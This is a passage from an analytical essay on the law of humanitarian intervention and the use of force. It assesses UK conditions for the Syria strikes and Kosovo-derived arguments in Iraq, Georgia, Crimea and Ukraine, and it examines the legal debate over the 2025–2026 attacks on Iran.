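|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair, 1999 | Implied | No | Yes | No | Partly | The intervening governments |
| Independent International Commission on Kosovo, 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | A coalition of states, if no main UN body condemns it |
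| International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Security Council; failing that, General Assembly or regional body |
| United Nations panel, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Security Council |
| Brazilian government, 2011 | Assumed | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Security Council; exceptionally, General Assembly |
| UK government, 2013 and 2018 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No separate condition | The acting government |
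| Koh in Just Security, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The acting states first, other states afterwards |

### Ghouta and the Commons vote of 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in the Ghouta area. Estimates of the dead ranged from several hundred to more than 1,400. UN inspectors later confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired it. American and allied intelligence services blamed the Syrian government, while Russia blamed the rebels.

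The British government published its three conditions on 29 August and said that Syria would "clearly" meet them all. It had a good case on the condition requiring evidence of distress, with over 100,000 people reported dead and nearly two million refugees. The wording of that condition helped its case, because it requires general acceptance that people are suffering but not of who is responsible.

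The claim that there was no practicable alternative turned out to be wrong, or at least premature. The government reasoned that the Security Council had blocked meaningful action for two years, and that if the Council blocked it again, force would be the only option left. That evening the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion supporting military action in principle, and Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result. President Obama then asked Congress to approve American strikes. Before Congress could vote, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. The Security Council endorsed the plan on 27 September, and by the following summer Syria had handed over its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes.

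Koh credits Obama's threat of force with bringing about this diplomacy, and he is probably right. But in that case only the threat was needed, and the UN Charter bans threats of force too. Bombing in August was plainly not the only option.

### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

Syria had not given up all its chemical weapons. On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed about 80 people in the town of Khan Sheikhoun, and two days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat airbase. It offered no legal justification. *Assessing US Justifications for Using Force* cites the lawyers Marko Milanovic, who called the strike "clearly illegal", and Marty Lederman, who thought it probably violated the UN Charter.

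Britain did not take part in the American strike, but applying its conditions to the strike gives a mixed result. The strike was certainly limited, since it hit one airbase once. The distress was real, although UN investigators did not publicly blame the Syrian air force for the attack until September. The case for last resort was weaker, because the United States struck while Council members were still negotiating a resolution, which Russia vetoed the following week.

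On 7 April 2018 another chemical attack hit Douma, one of the last rebel-held towns near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. The UK government's *Syria action* (2018) records that the Cabinet agreed to the British strikes after considering advice from the Attorney General and the National Security Council. Parliament did not vote beforehand. Prime Minister Theresa May explained the decision to the Commons on 16 April. In the UK government's *PM statement on Syria* (2018), she said the conditions were the ones Britain had used for Kosovo.

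A separate statement of the legal position, also titled *Syria action*, applies the conditions one by one. As evidence of distress, the UK government cited more than 400,000 deaths in the war, the displacement of over half the population, and up to 75 deaths at Douma. But the strikes targeted only chemical weapons, which had caused a small fraction of the deaths, so they could not have relieved most of the distress cited to justify them. The government used the suffering of the whole war to show that the emergency was grave enough, then used the narrow choice of targets to show that its response was proportionate.

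To show that there was no alternative, the British government pointed to Russia's veto that week of a new body to investigate chemical attacks. It also said that diplomacy, sanctions and the American strike of 2017 had not stopped the attacks. The 2017 strike is an awkward example for Britain, because its failure is also a reason to doubt that another strike would work. The allies could answer that they hit more targets in 2018, but the British conditions did not require them to show that this would make enough difference.

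The limits on force were the easiest conditions to satisfy. The allies struck three sites on one night, and the government said it was not trying to change the regime or intervene in the civil war.

### Akande's opinion and the missing support of other states

Tom Watson, deputy leader of the opposition Labour Party, asked the Oxford international lawyer Dapo Akande to respond. In a legal opinion dated two days after the strikes, *The Legality of the UK's Air Strikes on the Assad Government*, Akande (2018) found that they had broken the UN Charter and international law.

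Akande's main objection was that hardly any state shares Britain's legal view. Belgium and Denmark were the only other European states he named as accepting a right of humanitarian intervention. The United States and France, which bombed Syria alongside Britain, had never claimed such a right and gave no legal justification for the strikes. The Group of 77, with about 130 members, rejected the right again at a summit in April 2000. So few states support the right that it lacks both the general practice and the acceptance as law that a customary rule requires.

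He also argued that customary law could not create the exception even with more support, because the Charter takes priority and the ban on force is a peremptory norm. This part of the opinion is more open to dispute, because the Charter's priority clause, Article 103, mentions only conflicting international agreements, and lawyers disagree about whether the whole of Article 2(4) is peremptory. States could also reinterpret the Charter through their practice, but Akande pointed out that all the parties would have to agree to the new reading, and they clearly do not.

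Even under the British conditions, Akande doubted that the strikes were lawful. It was not clear that they would bring "immediate and urgent relief", and they came before inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could reach Douma. The OPCW later supported much of the British account. In 2019 it found reasonable grounds to believe that attackers had used a toxic chemical containing chlorine, and in 2023 it blamed the Syrian air force and counted 43 dead. But a government that claims to meet the condition of general acceptance when it acts cannot rely on acceptance that comes years later.

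Akande thought that Britain could have asked the General Assembly to endorse action under *Uniting for peace*. The Assembly had acted on Syria in 2016, voting by 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up a body to collect evidence of crimes there. But a two-thirds majority for bombing would have been much harder to find. ICISS had warned in 2001 that such majorities were unlikely in all but very exceptional cases.

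### What happened to chemical attacks

The British government said in 2018 that Syria had continued its "persistent use of chemical weapons", which is good evidence that the 2017 strike did not achieve its aim. There is less evidence about whether the 2018 strikes achieved theirs. No confirmed attack on the scale of Douma followed, although the United States accused Syria of using chlorine in Latakia province in May 2019.

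The strikes may have deterred the government, but it also had less reason to use gas. The rebels in Douma agreed to leave within a day or so of the attack, and by the summer of 2018 the government had retaken the rest of the Damascus suburbs and most of the south. The strikes also did not dismantle the chemical programme. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW had information about more than 100 further sites that might have been connected with the programme.

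### Whether the lists restrained anyone

Supporters of lists hope that a government that must meet published conditions will use force less often and more carefully. Prospect's *Tony Blair is having second thoughts on war* credits Blair's five questions with "at least a notional role" in later British decisions both to fight and not to fight. Critics reply that a government that has already decided to act can use a list to work out what to say.

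The Syrian case mostly supports the critics. In 2013 and again in 2018, ministers assessed their own case and found that it met every condition. The government kept the wording of the conditions almost unchanged between the two statements and applied them to new facts. It also counted Russia's vetoes, which were supposed to prevent force, as evidence that no alternative to force remained.

The Commons stopped the government from using force in 2013, but the three conditions do not seem to have decided the vote. Many MPs were thinking about the faulty intelligence used to justify the invasion of Iraq. Britain's limits on force may have kept the 2018 strikes small, but the Americans kept their 2017 strike small without any such list, and all three governments wanted to avoid killing Russian troops in Syria.

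Publishing the conditions allowed others to check Britain's claims against them, as Akande did within two days. He could not do the same for the United States or France, which had stated no legal test. Koh asked in 2017 whether the world could live with states regularly intervening on humanitarian grounds without a formal legal justification. Britain's openness was better than that, although it exposed the strikes to criticism without making them harder to carry out.

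The conditions can restrain a government only if someone else applies them before it acts. ICISS and the UN panel gave that role mainly to the Security Council, but over Syria this would have left the decision with Russia, which had a veto and was fighting on Assad's side. *Global Britain*, a review of the 2018 strikes by British MPs, says that when a state manifestly fails to protect its citizens, non-intervention "often results in appalling human suffering".

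## How the same arguments were used for Iraq, Georgia and Ukraine

Most NATO members had tried to keep Kosovo from becoming a precedent, with little success. Supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq borrowed parts of the case for Kosovo, and Russia borrowed from it in Georgia, in Crimea and in its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Each time, the government using force made a more conventional argument in its legal submissions than in its speeches.

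### Iraq, 2003

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. In letters to the Security Council that day, they relied on permission the Council had given in 1990, when Resolution 678 authorized states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait from Iraqi occupation and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687 of 1991 set the ceasefire terms, which required Iraq to disarm. In November 2002, Resolution 1441 found Iraq in "material breach" of those terms and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. The two governments concluded that Iraq had not complied, and that this revived the 1990 permission.

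The last step is the weakest, because Resolution 1441 provided for the Council to meet again if Iraq failed to comply. The US ambassador had assured members that the text contained no "hidden triggers", and Britain spent weeks seeking a further resolution before giving up for lack of votes. Brookings' *Why the War Wasn't Illegal* argues that no resolution explicitly prohibited force. But the Charter already prohibits it, so the invaders needed permission. Kirgis (2003) reports in *Armed Force in Iraq* that President Bush also claimed a sovereign authority to use force for national security, which is closer to Acheson's position in 1963 than to anything in the Charter.

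Defenders of the Kosovo campaign also argued that earlier Security Council resolutions implicitly permitted force. But the United States and Britain had already used this argument when they bombed Iraq in December 1998, before the Kosovo campaign. Kosovo seems to have had more influence on how much legal doubt the British government would tolerate. In confidential advice on 7 March 2003, the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, reminded Tony Blair that British forces had fought in Kosovo on a case that was "no more than reasonably arguable". He thought a reasonable case existed for Iraq too. But he saw no reason to consider humanitarian intervention an appropriate basis for this war, and no legal basis for ignoring a veto because it was unreasonable.

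On 17 March 2003 Bush told Iraqis, "The day of your liberation is near." But *Iraq and the Use of Force* (2005) notes that the coalition deliberately left humanitarian intervention out of its legal case, although the argument was becoming more persuasive. Saddam Hussein's worst massacres had taken place in the 1980s and in 1991, so there was no emergency of the kind Greenwood's or Cassese's conditions require. The humanitarian argument became more prominent after the invasion, when inspectors could not find the weapons. In *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005), Tesón defends the war as a humanitarian intervention because it removed a dictator, while Roth replies that such claims have given intervention a bad name.

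### Slaughter's three tests

Anne-Marie Slaughter, who was then a dean at Princeton and president of the American Society of International Law, applied the Kosovo verdict to Iraq most directly. She did not dispute that the war was unlawful, and in a pre-war interview, Slaughter and Gwertzman's *International Law Expert Says U.S. Should Delay an Iraq Attack*, she estimated that eight in ten experts would call an invasion without solid Security Council authorization a violation. But in March 2003 she argued in the New York Times that the war might prove "illegal but legitimate". According to O'Connell's *Iraq* (2004), she made the same case in a speech to the society that spring and provoked "a great debate".

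In *The duty to prevent*, Slaughter (2004) recalls the three tests she had set for whether the invasion of Iraq would be legitimate "in the eyes of the international community". The invaders had to find weapons of mass destruction, the Iraqi people had to welcome the invaders, and the United States and Britain had to return to the UN as quickly as possible after the fighting. A year later she judged that the invasion had not fully met any of these tests. Nobody had found weapons. Most Iraqis were glad to be rid of Saddam, but resistance to the occupation was strong and growing. The United States had gone back to the UN only when it could not broker a political settlement alone. She concluded that the war was both illegal and illegitimate.

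Slaughter deserves credit for setting tests that the war could fail and then saying that it had failed them. But a government could not have applied any of the three tests before invading, so they could not have helped it decide. Her later reasoning also undermines them. In 2004 she compared the invasion to a police search on a false warrant. Finding evidence does not make such a search acceptable, and by the same reasoning, finding weapons would not have made up for the lack of authorization.

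The members of the Kosovo Commission had not meant their phrase "illegal but legitimate" to be applied this broadly. Richard Falk, a member, considered whether the Iraq war fit that description in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *The Iraq War and the Future of International Law* (2004), and answered with a "resounding 'no'". CounterPunch's *After Iraq Does the UN War Prevention System Have a Future* (2003) prefers the Commission's verdict to attempts to make the Kosovo war lawful, but says the doctrine has a "troublesome elasticity".

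### Georgia, 2008

South Ossetia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s, and Russia kept peacekeepers there and gave passports to most of its inhabitants. On the night of 7 August 2008 Georgian forces shelled its capital, Tskhinvali. Russian troops drove them out and then advanced far into the rest of Georgia.

Russia told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence under Article 51 after attacks on its peacekeepers and citizens. In public, its leaders accused Georgia of genocide, and the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russian law obliged the country to exercise its "responsibility to protect". Lavrov was claiming that Russia could act without the Council to protect people abroad whom it had made Russian citizens, which was not the principle that states had endorsed in 2005.

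An inquiry commissioned by the European Union and led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini found in September 2009 that Georgia's attack on Tskhinvali was unlawful. It found that Russia could lawfully defend its peacekeepers, but that much of the later Russian campaign went far beyond what defence required. It found no basis in law or in the evidence for the genocide allegation. Russian officials had first put civilian deaths at about 2,000 and later reduced the figure to 162. The inquiry also found that most of the people with new Russian passports were not Russian nationals under international law, and that South Ossetian forces had driven ethnic Georgians from their villages.

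The inquiry rejected humanitarian intervention as a justification, partly because Russia had consistently denied that NATO had any such right in Kosovo in 1999. It also noted that Russia had important interests of its own in South Ossetia.

Kosovo probably had more influence on what Russia did after the fighting than on its decision to fight. Kosovo had declared independence in February 2008, and the United States and most EU members had recognized it. When Russia recognized the breakaway regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia that August, President Dmitry Medvedev wrote in the Financial Times that there could not be one rule for some and another for others. The invasion had more immediate causes, including the Georgian attack and NATO's promise in April that Georgia would one day become a member.

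### Crimea, 2014

In late February 2014, after protesters had forced Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, to flee Kyiv, Russian soldiers without insignia took control of Crimea. At the Security Council, Russia's ambassador presented a letter in which Yanukovych asked for Russian troops, so Russia's formal justification was that it had been invited. But Yanukovych no longer controlled the country, and parliament had removed him from office.

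Crimea held a referendum under Russian control on 16 March. Vladimir Putin recognized Crimea as independent the next day, within hours of its declaration, according to *Putin OKs draft treaty to make Crimea part of Russia*. On 18 March he told parliament that Crimeans had asked for help "in defending their rights and lives", as quoted in *Umfrage* by bpb, Germany's civic education agency. He also said they had followed the "well-known Kosovo precedent", as quoted in TASS's *Putin says Crimean referendum follows Kosovo precedent* (2014).

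Putin defended Crimea's declaration of independence by quoting an American submission in the Kosovo case and the International Court of Justice's 2010 advisory opinion, in which the judges found that general international law contains no ban on such declarations. He left out their qualification that a declaration may be unlawful if it is connected with an unlawful use of force. Crimea's declaration plainly was connected with one, since Russian troops had seized the peninsula before the vote.

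Russia's case for Crimea lacked other facts that had supported the case for Kosovo. UN human rights monitors reported in April that attacks on ethnic Russians in Ukraine had been neither systematic nor widespread. Kosovo declared independence nearly nine years after the war, and no state that had bombed Yugoslavia annexed it, whereas Russia annexed Crimea within a month of sending in troops. LSE's *There is no precedent in Kosovo for what took place in Crimea* (2014) argues that the comparison fails for this reason.

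Opinio Juris' *Kosovo, South Ossetia, and Crimea* (2014) quotes Putin asking what made Kosovo "so special" in Western eyes. He said the supposed difference was the number of deaths, and asked whether that was a legal argument. This was the most important difference, and it would be a legal argument under any of the proposed tests for humanitarian intervention, because they all start by requiring large-scale killing. But most NATO governments had never adopted a test, so they could not easily say which of Kosovo's features another state would have to match. In 1999, Bruno Simma had urged them to spell this out.

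Kosovo's independence did not necessarily cause the annexation of Crimea. Highbrow Magazine's *Vladimir Putin, the Crimea, and Double Standards* points out that Putin relied on it as a precedent while Russia still refused to recognize it. Russia also had a naval base in Crimea and feared losing Ukraine to the West. The precedent seems to have served mainly as a reply to Western critics, which is still of some use to a government that wants other states to stay neutral.

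### Ukraine, 2022

On 24 February 2022 Putin announced a "special military operation" to protect people from "abuse and genocide by the Kiev regime". He meant the inhabitants of the Donbas in eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists had fought the government since 2014. In the same speech he complained of Western wars in Yugoslavia, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The legal claim was again self-defence, specifically collective self-defence on behalf of two separatist "republics" that Russia had recognized three days earlier. Russia sent the text of the speech to the Security Council as its report under Article 51.

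The genocide that Russia alleged in the Donbas was not taking place. The war there had killed over 3,000 civilians on both sides since 2014, but most died in its first two years, and UN monitors recorded 25 civilian deaths from the fighting in 2021.

Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice two days after the invasion. The 1948 Genocide Convention lets the Court hear disputes about genocide, so Ukraine asked the judges to declare that Ukraine had committed none and that Russia could not use a false accusation to justify force. Russia did not attend the first hearing, but wrote to the Court that it was relying on self-defence, not the Convention. It had therefore dropped the genocide claim as a legal argument within two weeks of making it the stated purpose of the war.

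On 16 March 2022 the judges ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its military operations immediately, but Russia ignored the order. The judges said they had seen no evidence to support the accusation, and doubted that the Convention allows one state to use force in another to prevent or punish an alleged genocide.

The main ruling so far went partly against Ukraine. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 2 February 2024* (2024), the judges held by twelve votes to four that they had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claims against Russia. Even if Russia had accused Ukraine of genocide in bad faith, that would not breach Russia's duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent and punish genocide. The judges reasoned that when a state abusively invokes a treaty, its argument fails, but it does not violate the treaty merely by making that argument.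 Other rules govern the use of force, and the judges had no power to apply them in this case. They added that a state cannot rely on its duty to prevent genocide to go beyond those rules, so the Convention does not give states permission to use force unilaterally.

The International Court of Justice allowed only one of Ukraine's requests to proceed, which was for a declaration that there is no credible evidence of genocide by Ukraine in the Donbas. Joan Donoghue, then the Court's president, regretted that the judges would now examine the legality of only Ukraine's conduct. According to the Court's *Counter-claims made by the Russian Federation* (2025), Russia filed counter-claims in November 2024. On 5 December 2025 the judges admitted eight of them by eleven votes to four. Russia now accuses Ukraine of committing and inciting genocide.

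Donets, Bezhanishvili and colleagues (2026), in *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v Russia Genocide Case*, object that Russia can seek a finding that Ukraine broke the Convention, while Ukraine can no longer seek one against Russia. The criticism is fair, though Ukraine may still contest the scope and admissibility of the counter-claims. The judges decided only to hear Russia's arguments, although the Russian state news agency TASS presented the order as recognition that they were valid. According to Ukrinform's *Genocide case*, the next written arguments are due from Ukraine by 7 December 2026 and from Russia by 7 December 2027. A final judgment therefore looks unlikely before 2028, six years after the invasion.

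Combe argues in *The Russian Reversal* that forty years of novel or vague American justifications created "de facto precedents" for Russia and China to use. This explains the wording of Russia's case well, but it explains the war less convincingly. Putin had published a long essay in 2021 claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, a belief that did not depend on the precedents of Kosovo or Iraq.

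### Do exceptions invite pretexts?

The usual historical warning is the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where about three million German-speakers lived. In September 1938 Adolf Hitler told a Nazi rally and then the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that the Czechs were persecuting them. German-speakers did have real grievances, but the evidence that Hitler was using them as a pretext is unusually clear, because he had told his generals in May that he intended to destroy Czechoslovakia. Britain and France agreed at Munich to give him the region, and the following March he occupied the rest of the Czech lands.

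Lawyers have worried for centuries that states would abuse a right of humanitarian intervention. Goodman (2006), in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War*, traces the dispute to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who defended wars to rescue the oppressed in 1625. Grotius admitted that greedy rulers would abuse the right, but argued that this did not invalidate it, just as piracy does not make sailing unlawful. Vattel replied that the doctrine gave ambitious rulers "numberless pretexts". The American lawyer Oscar Schachter thought it better to tolerate a necessary breach than to adopt a rule that would open a wide gap in the ban on force. In a 1980s paper, the British Foreign Office said that the scope for abuse "argues strongly" against creating such a right, but by 1992 the foreign secretary was relying on one in Iraq.

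Ryan Goodman, then at Harvard Law School, argued that a legal right of humanitarian intervention might discourage wars with ulterior motives. A leader who wants territory but claims to be rescuing people has to convince the public. Supporters and officials may come to believe the claim, which makes it harder for the leader to switch to other aims. If the target government then stops the abuses, the leader has less reason to fight and can present a settlement as a success.

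Goodman's evidence comes from statistical studies of disputes between states since 1816. When a major power confronted a minor one, the probability of war was 0.478 if the dispute was about territory but 0.122 if it was about the other state's government. Researchers classified the disputes by what states had openly demanded, not by their private motives, which helps Goodman's argument because some of the demands were presumably pretexts. But the data had no category for humanitarian claims, and the researchers had classed Kosovo mainly as a dispute over foreign policy. Goodman accepts that his inferences "remain speculative". States may also fight less over another country's government because they care less about it. If so, a state that badly wants land would be no less willing to fight for it after describing its aim differently.

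Iraq is less damaging to Goodman's theory than it looks. He cites polls showing that only small minorities of Americans favoured invading to save Iraqis from Saddam, so the humanitarian argument did not win public support for the war.

Russia's wars since Goodman's article are harder for him to explain. Talk of rescue did not stop Russia from annexing Crimea, or from claiming to annex four more Ukrainian regions in September 2022. A public that believes its neighbour is committing genocide may also be less willing to accept a compromise. Goodman's own historical sources show this effect in the Victorian statesman Lord Palmerston, who sometimes felt bound to act on his rhetoric and pressed his negotiators not to make concessions. However, Goodman expected the effects to vary with the type of government, and Russia's tight control of its media makes its public unlikely to hold leaders to their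 word.

Critics of a legal exception for humanitarian intervention have many examples of pretexts, but no comparison between a world with the exception and one without it. Russia made its humanitarian claims while most governments, including its own, denied that any right of humanitarian intervention existed, so keeping such interventions illegal did not prevent the pretexts. Heller thinks powerful states are very likely to use the protection of civilians as a pretext, but he has in mind states that nobody can hold accountable, which a change in the law would probably affect least.

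The critics have a stronger argument when they say that an exception would make pretexts harder to answer. In 2009 the Tagliavini inquiry could reject Russia's humanitarian argument without deciding exactly how many people had died in Tskhinvali, because Russia had no legal right to intervene on humanitarian grounds. Under a legal exception, the argument would have depended on disputed facts in a war zone, and the inquiry took nine months to report on a five-day war.

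## The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026 they began a much larger war, which had not ended by early December. Both governments claimed self-defence. Most international lawyers rejected that claim in 2026, but several Western governments supported the attack or declined to judge it, and commentators began to ask whether the "illegal but legitimate" argument had returned.

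### What Iran had and what inspectors could see

A 2015 agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent. The United States withdrew from it in 2018, and Iran gradually went far beyond the limit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A bomb normally needs about 90 per cent, and with further enrichment the stockpile would have been enough for roughly ten bombs. But US intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA was then inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily.

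On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had not cooperated fully since 2019 over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. According to a later IAEA report, whose text the Iranian outlet Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency's inspectors stopped work when the attacks began and left the country at the end of the month.

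The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, and President Donald Trump said they had "obliterated" the sites. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing started. Inspectors were due there on 13 June but never got in (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. By February 2026, Iran had probably lost most of its capacity to enrich uranium, but nobody outside the country could confirm where its existing stock was.

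The 2026 attack came days after inconclusive talks between American and Iranian negotiators. The Jerusalem Post reports that the first strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the country's leadership. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

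### From an imminent attack to decades of hostility

Trump said that Iran was "going to attack first". If he was right, the American attack was anticipatory force, which some lawyers accept. But the White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefly suggested instead that Israel might have struck alone and that Iran would then have retaliated against American troops. He was right to retreat from this argument, because it would let a state claim self-defence on the grounds that its own ally had decided to attack.

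The military lawyer Michael Schmitt had been open to treating Israel's June 2025 strikes as lawful anticipatory self-defence. But shortly before the 2026 war, he wrote with Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman that the law did not then permit an attack on Iran, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026).

Other defenders of the war argue that "imminent" no longer means "soon". Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, makes this case in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*. He relies on a 2016 Obama administration report, in which the factors for judging imminence include the likely scale of an attack and the chance of a later opportunity to stop it. He also cites the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of cyber operations that uses the phrase "last feasible window of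 opportunity". Iran had lost more than 70 air-defence systems and radars in June 2025 and was trying to buy replacements. Rubio said that in 12 to 18 months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could touch its nuclear programme.

Israel used the same reasoning to justify its attack on Osirak in 1981, and it has the same weakness here. The *Tallinn Manual* also requires that the attacker be clearly committed to launching an attack. Rubio described when Iran would become hard to bomb but gave no date for an Iranian attack. His estimate also left at least a year to continue the talks or go to the Security Council.

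In its formal case, the American government denies that a new war began in February. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, called the campaign "only the latest round of an ongoing international armed conflict" in a statement published on 21 April and reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that the conflict had begun by June 2025 and was still under way in February. Lewis and Zengerle report his conclusion that the United States therefore did not need to assess whether an Iranian attack was imminent. Israel took a similar view when it defended the killing of Khamenei.

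Dunlap supports the argument with a 1995 ruling of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that an armed conflict between states continues until a general conclusion of peace. But the tribunal was deciding how long the laws of war apply, including those that protect prisoners during a truce. It does not follow that either side may resume bombing. Dunlap also quotes Brian Egan, a legal adviser under Obama, who said that a state need not reassess imminence before each strike. Egan was speaking of armed groups, and of cases where the state's first resort to force was lawful and hostilities had not ended. The United States entered the June 2025 fighting by bombing Iran, so it cannot rely on that conflict without first showing that it was entitled to join it.

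Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, objects in Just Security that an ongoing conflict is a "red herring" because the United States still has not shown that Iran carried out an armed attack on it or on Israel that would justify the war. As the Carnegie Endowment points out, the burden of justification lies with the state using force.

The broadest claim goes back to the Iranian revolution of 1979. On the first day of the war, the US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, told the Security Council that 47 years of Iranian hostility and terrorism amounted to a series of armed attacks. Rubinstein likewise cited "malign aggression over decades", including attacks by Iranian-backed militias and Iran's missile strikes on Israel in 2024 (The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran's 'Aggression' Over Decades* (2026)). Many of these attacks were real and deadly. By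 the Pentagon's count, Iranian-backed militias killed 603 American troops during the Iraq War.

Some lawyers accept that a series of smaller incidents can together amount to an armed attack. But self-defence is supposed to stop an attack, and most of these incidents had ended years earlier. A list of grievances also depends on the date it starts from. Dunlap's sources include Iran's missile attack on American bases in January 2020, which Iran launched because the United States had just killed its general Qassem Soleimani. If either government may count every hostile act since 1979, each has had a standing right to attack the other for most of that time.

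### Lawyers and governments disagree

Soon after the war began, the legal scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen wrote in Just Security that international lawyers broadly agreed the attack was unlawful. Shany and Cohen largely shared that view, although they had been more sympathetic in 2025. They thought then that Israel's strikes failed the test of imminence but formed part of its defence against a wider attack, which Iran had joined through its proxies after October 2023. The justification was weaker by February 2026, because ceasefires with Iran and with the Palestinian group Hamas had sharply reduced the fighting and the earlier strikes had set back the nuclear programme.

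Governments were much less critical. Australia and Canada declared support within hours. Britain, France and Germany said jointly that they had not taken part, but did not say whether the strikes were lawful. Britain had responded similarly in June 2025, when it said the United States had acted to "alleviate" a threat. These governments had faced a similar choice in January 2026, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

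A few governments said openly that the law was not decisive. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, thought classifying the attack under international law would have little effect and that this was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". The Dutch foreign minister said international law was not the only framework one could apply. His Belgian counterpart conceded that the operation did not comply with the rules but wanted this weighed against "the principle of reality". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, later said he supported the attacks "with regret" because they were "inconsistent with international law" (QOSHE's *Is War with Iran "Legal" and How Much Does it Matter?* (2026)).

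Spain was the first EU member to speak out strongly against the attack, and Italy later joined Spain in rejecting its legality. France also criticized the attack's legality but blamed Iran for the wider escalation. China and Russia condemned the attack outright. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation.

On 11 March the Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution condemned Iran's attacks on Jordan and the Gulf states and demanded that Iran stop them. ARY News' *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) notes that the resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. In 1981 the Council condemned the bombing of a single reactor less than two weeks after it happened, and the United States voted in favour.

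Bahrain's text had 135 co-sponsors, but they were defending countries that Iran had bombed, and a government could do that while thinking the original attack on Iran unlawful. A Russian draft calling for a general ceasefire got four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions, according to The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026). As with Kosovo, the failure of a Russian draft does not mean the Council endorsed the war, and the nine abstentions suggest that most members did not want to take a position.

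### Shany and Cohen and their critics

Shany and Cohen doubted that fear of Trump could fully explain this leniency. They thought many governments had stopped regarding Iran's rulers as legitimate after Iranian forces massacred thousands of protesters in January 2026, and that this view hardened when Iran carried out its threat to attack its neighbours. On this view, Western governments were treating the war much as they had treated Kosovo, accepting a doubtful legal case because they thought the cause just and the targeted government indefensible.

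Their other explanation was that the old right of self-preservation might be returning. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades and had supplied weapons to groups around it, yet the Security Council had not removed the threat. On a strict reading of the law, Israel had to wait until an attack was imminent or under way, but a government that believes its country may not survive that attack is unlikely to wait.

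They recommended neither idea. They called a revival of self-preservation "highly problematic" because any state could abuse it, and a moral exception would let each government make its own rules, since governments disagree about what is morally right. They wanted international institutions to deal with such threats before those threats became existential, but they also warned lawyers that they would become irrelevant if they lectured governments without offering workable solutions.

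Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) replies that the attackers were neither trying to improve the law nor forced to act outside it. They did not seek authorization from the Security Council or turn to the General Assembly or any regional organization. They could not blame a veto, because they would not have won the necessary nine votes in the Council anyway. Support should be easiest to win against an isolated government, so their failure even to try counts heavily against them.

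The reply also argues that a state that breaks a customary rule to change it must offer a new rule that everyone can use. Neither attacker did so. Trump had said in January that he did not need international law and that only his "own morality" limited him. Neither government would want Iran, or Israel's neighbours, to claim a right to attack whoever threatened them. The existing ban protects most endangered states, including Ukraine, better than a right of self-preservation that only states with strong militaries could exercise. The reply holds that the allies were either too weak to confront Trump or too attracted by the hope of a good outcome.

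The reply is right about the attackers. In their letters to the Security Council, they invoked ordinary self-defence, so formally they claimed to be obeying the existing rule and proposed no replacement. Allen Buchanan's defence of illegal acts that reform the law cannot justify the acts of a government that is not trying to reform it.

But Shany and Cohen were mainly explaining how other governments reacted, and their evidence for that is stronger than the reply suggests. Belgium and Canada acknowledged that the attacks conflicted with international law and still expressed sympathy or support. This is close to "illegal but legitimate", if legitimacy means acceptance by others. Support from allies who depended on American protection or feared American tariffs is weak evidence of acceptance, though. Trump threatened Spain with trade sanctions for taking the opposite view.

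### Comparing the war with Kosovo

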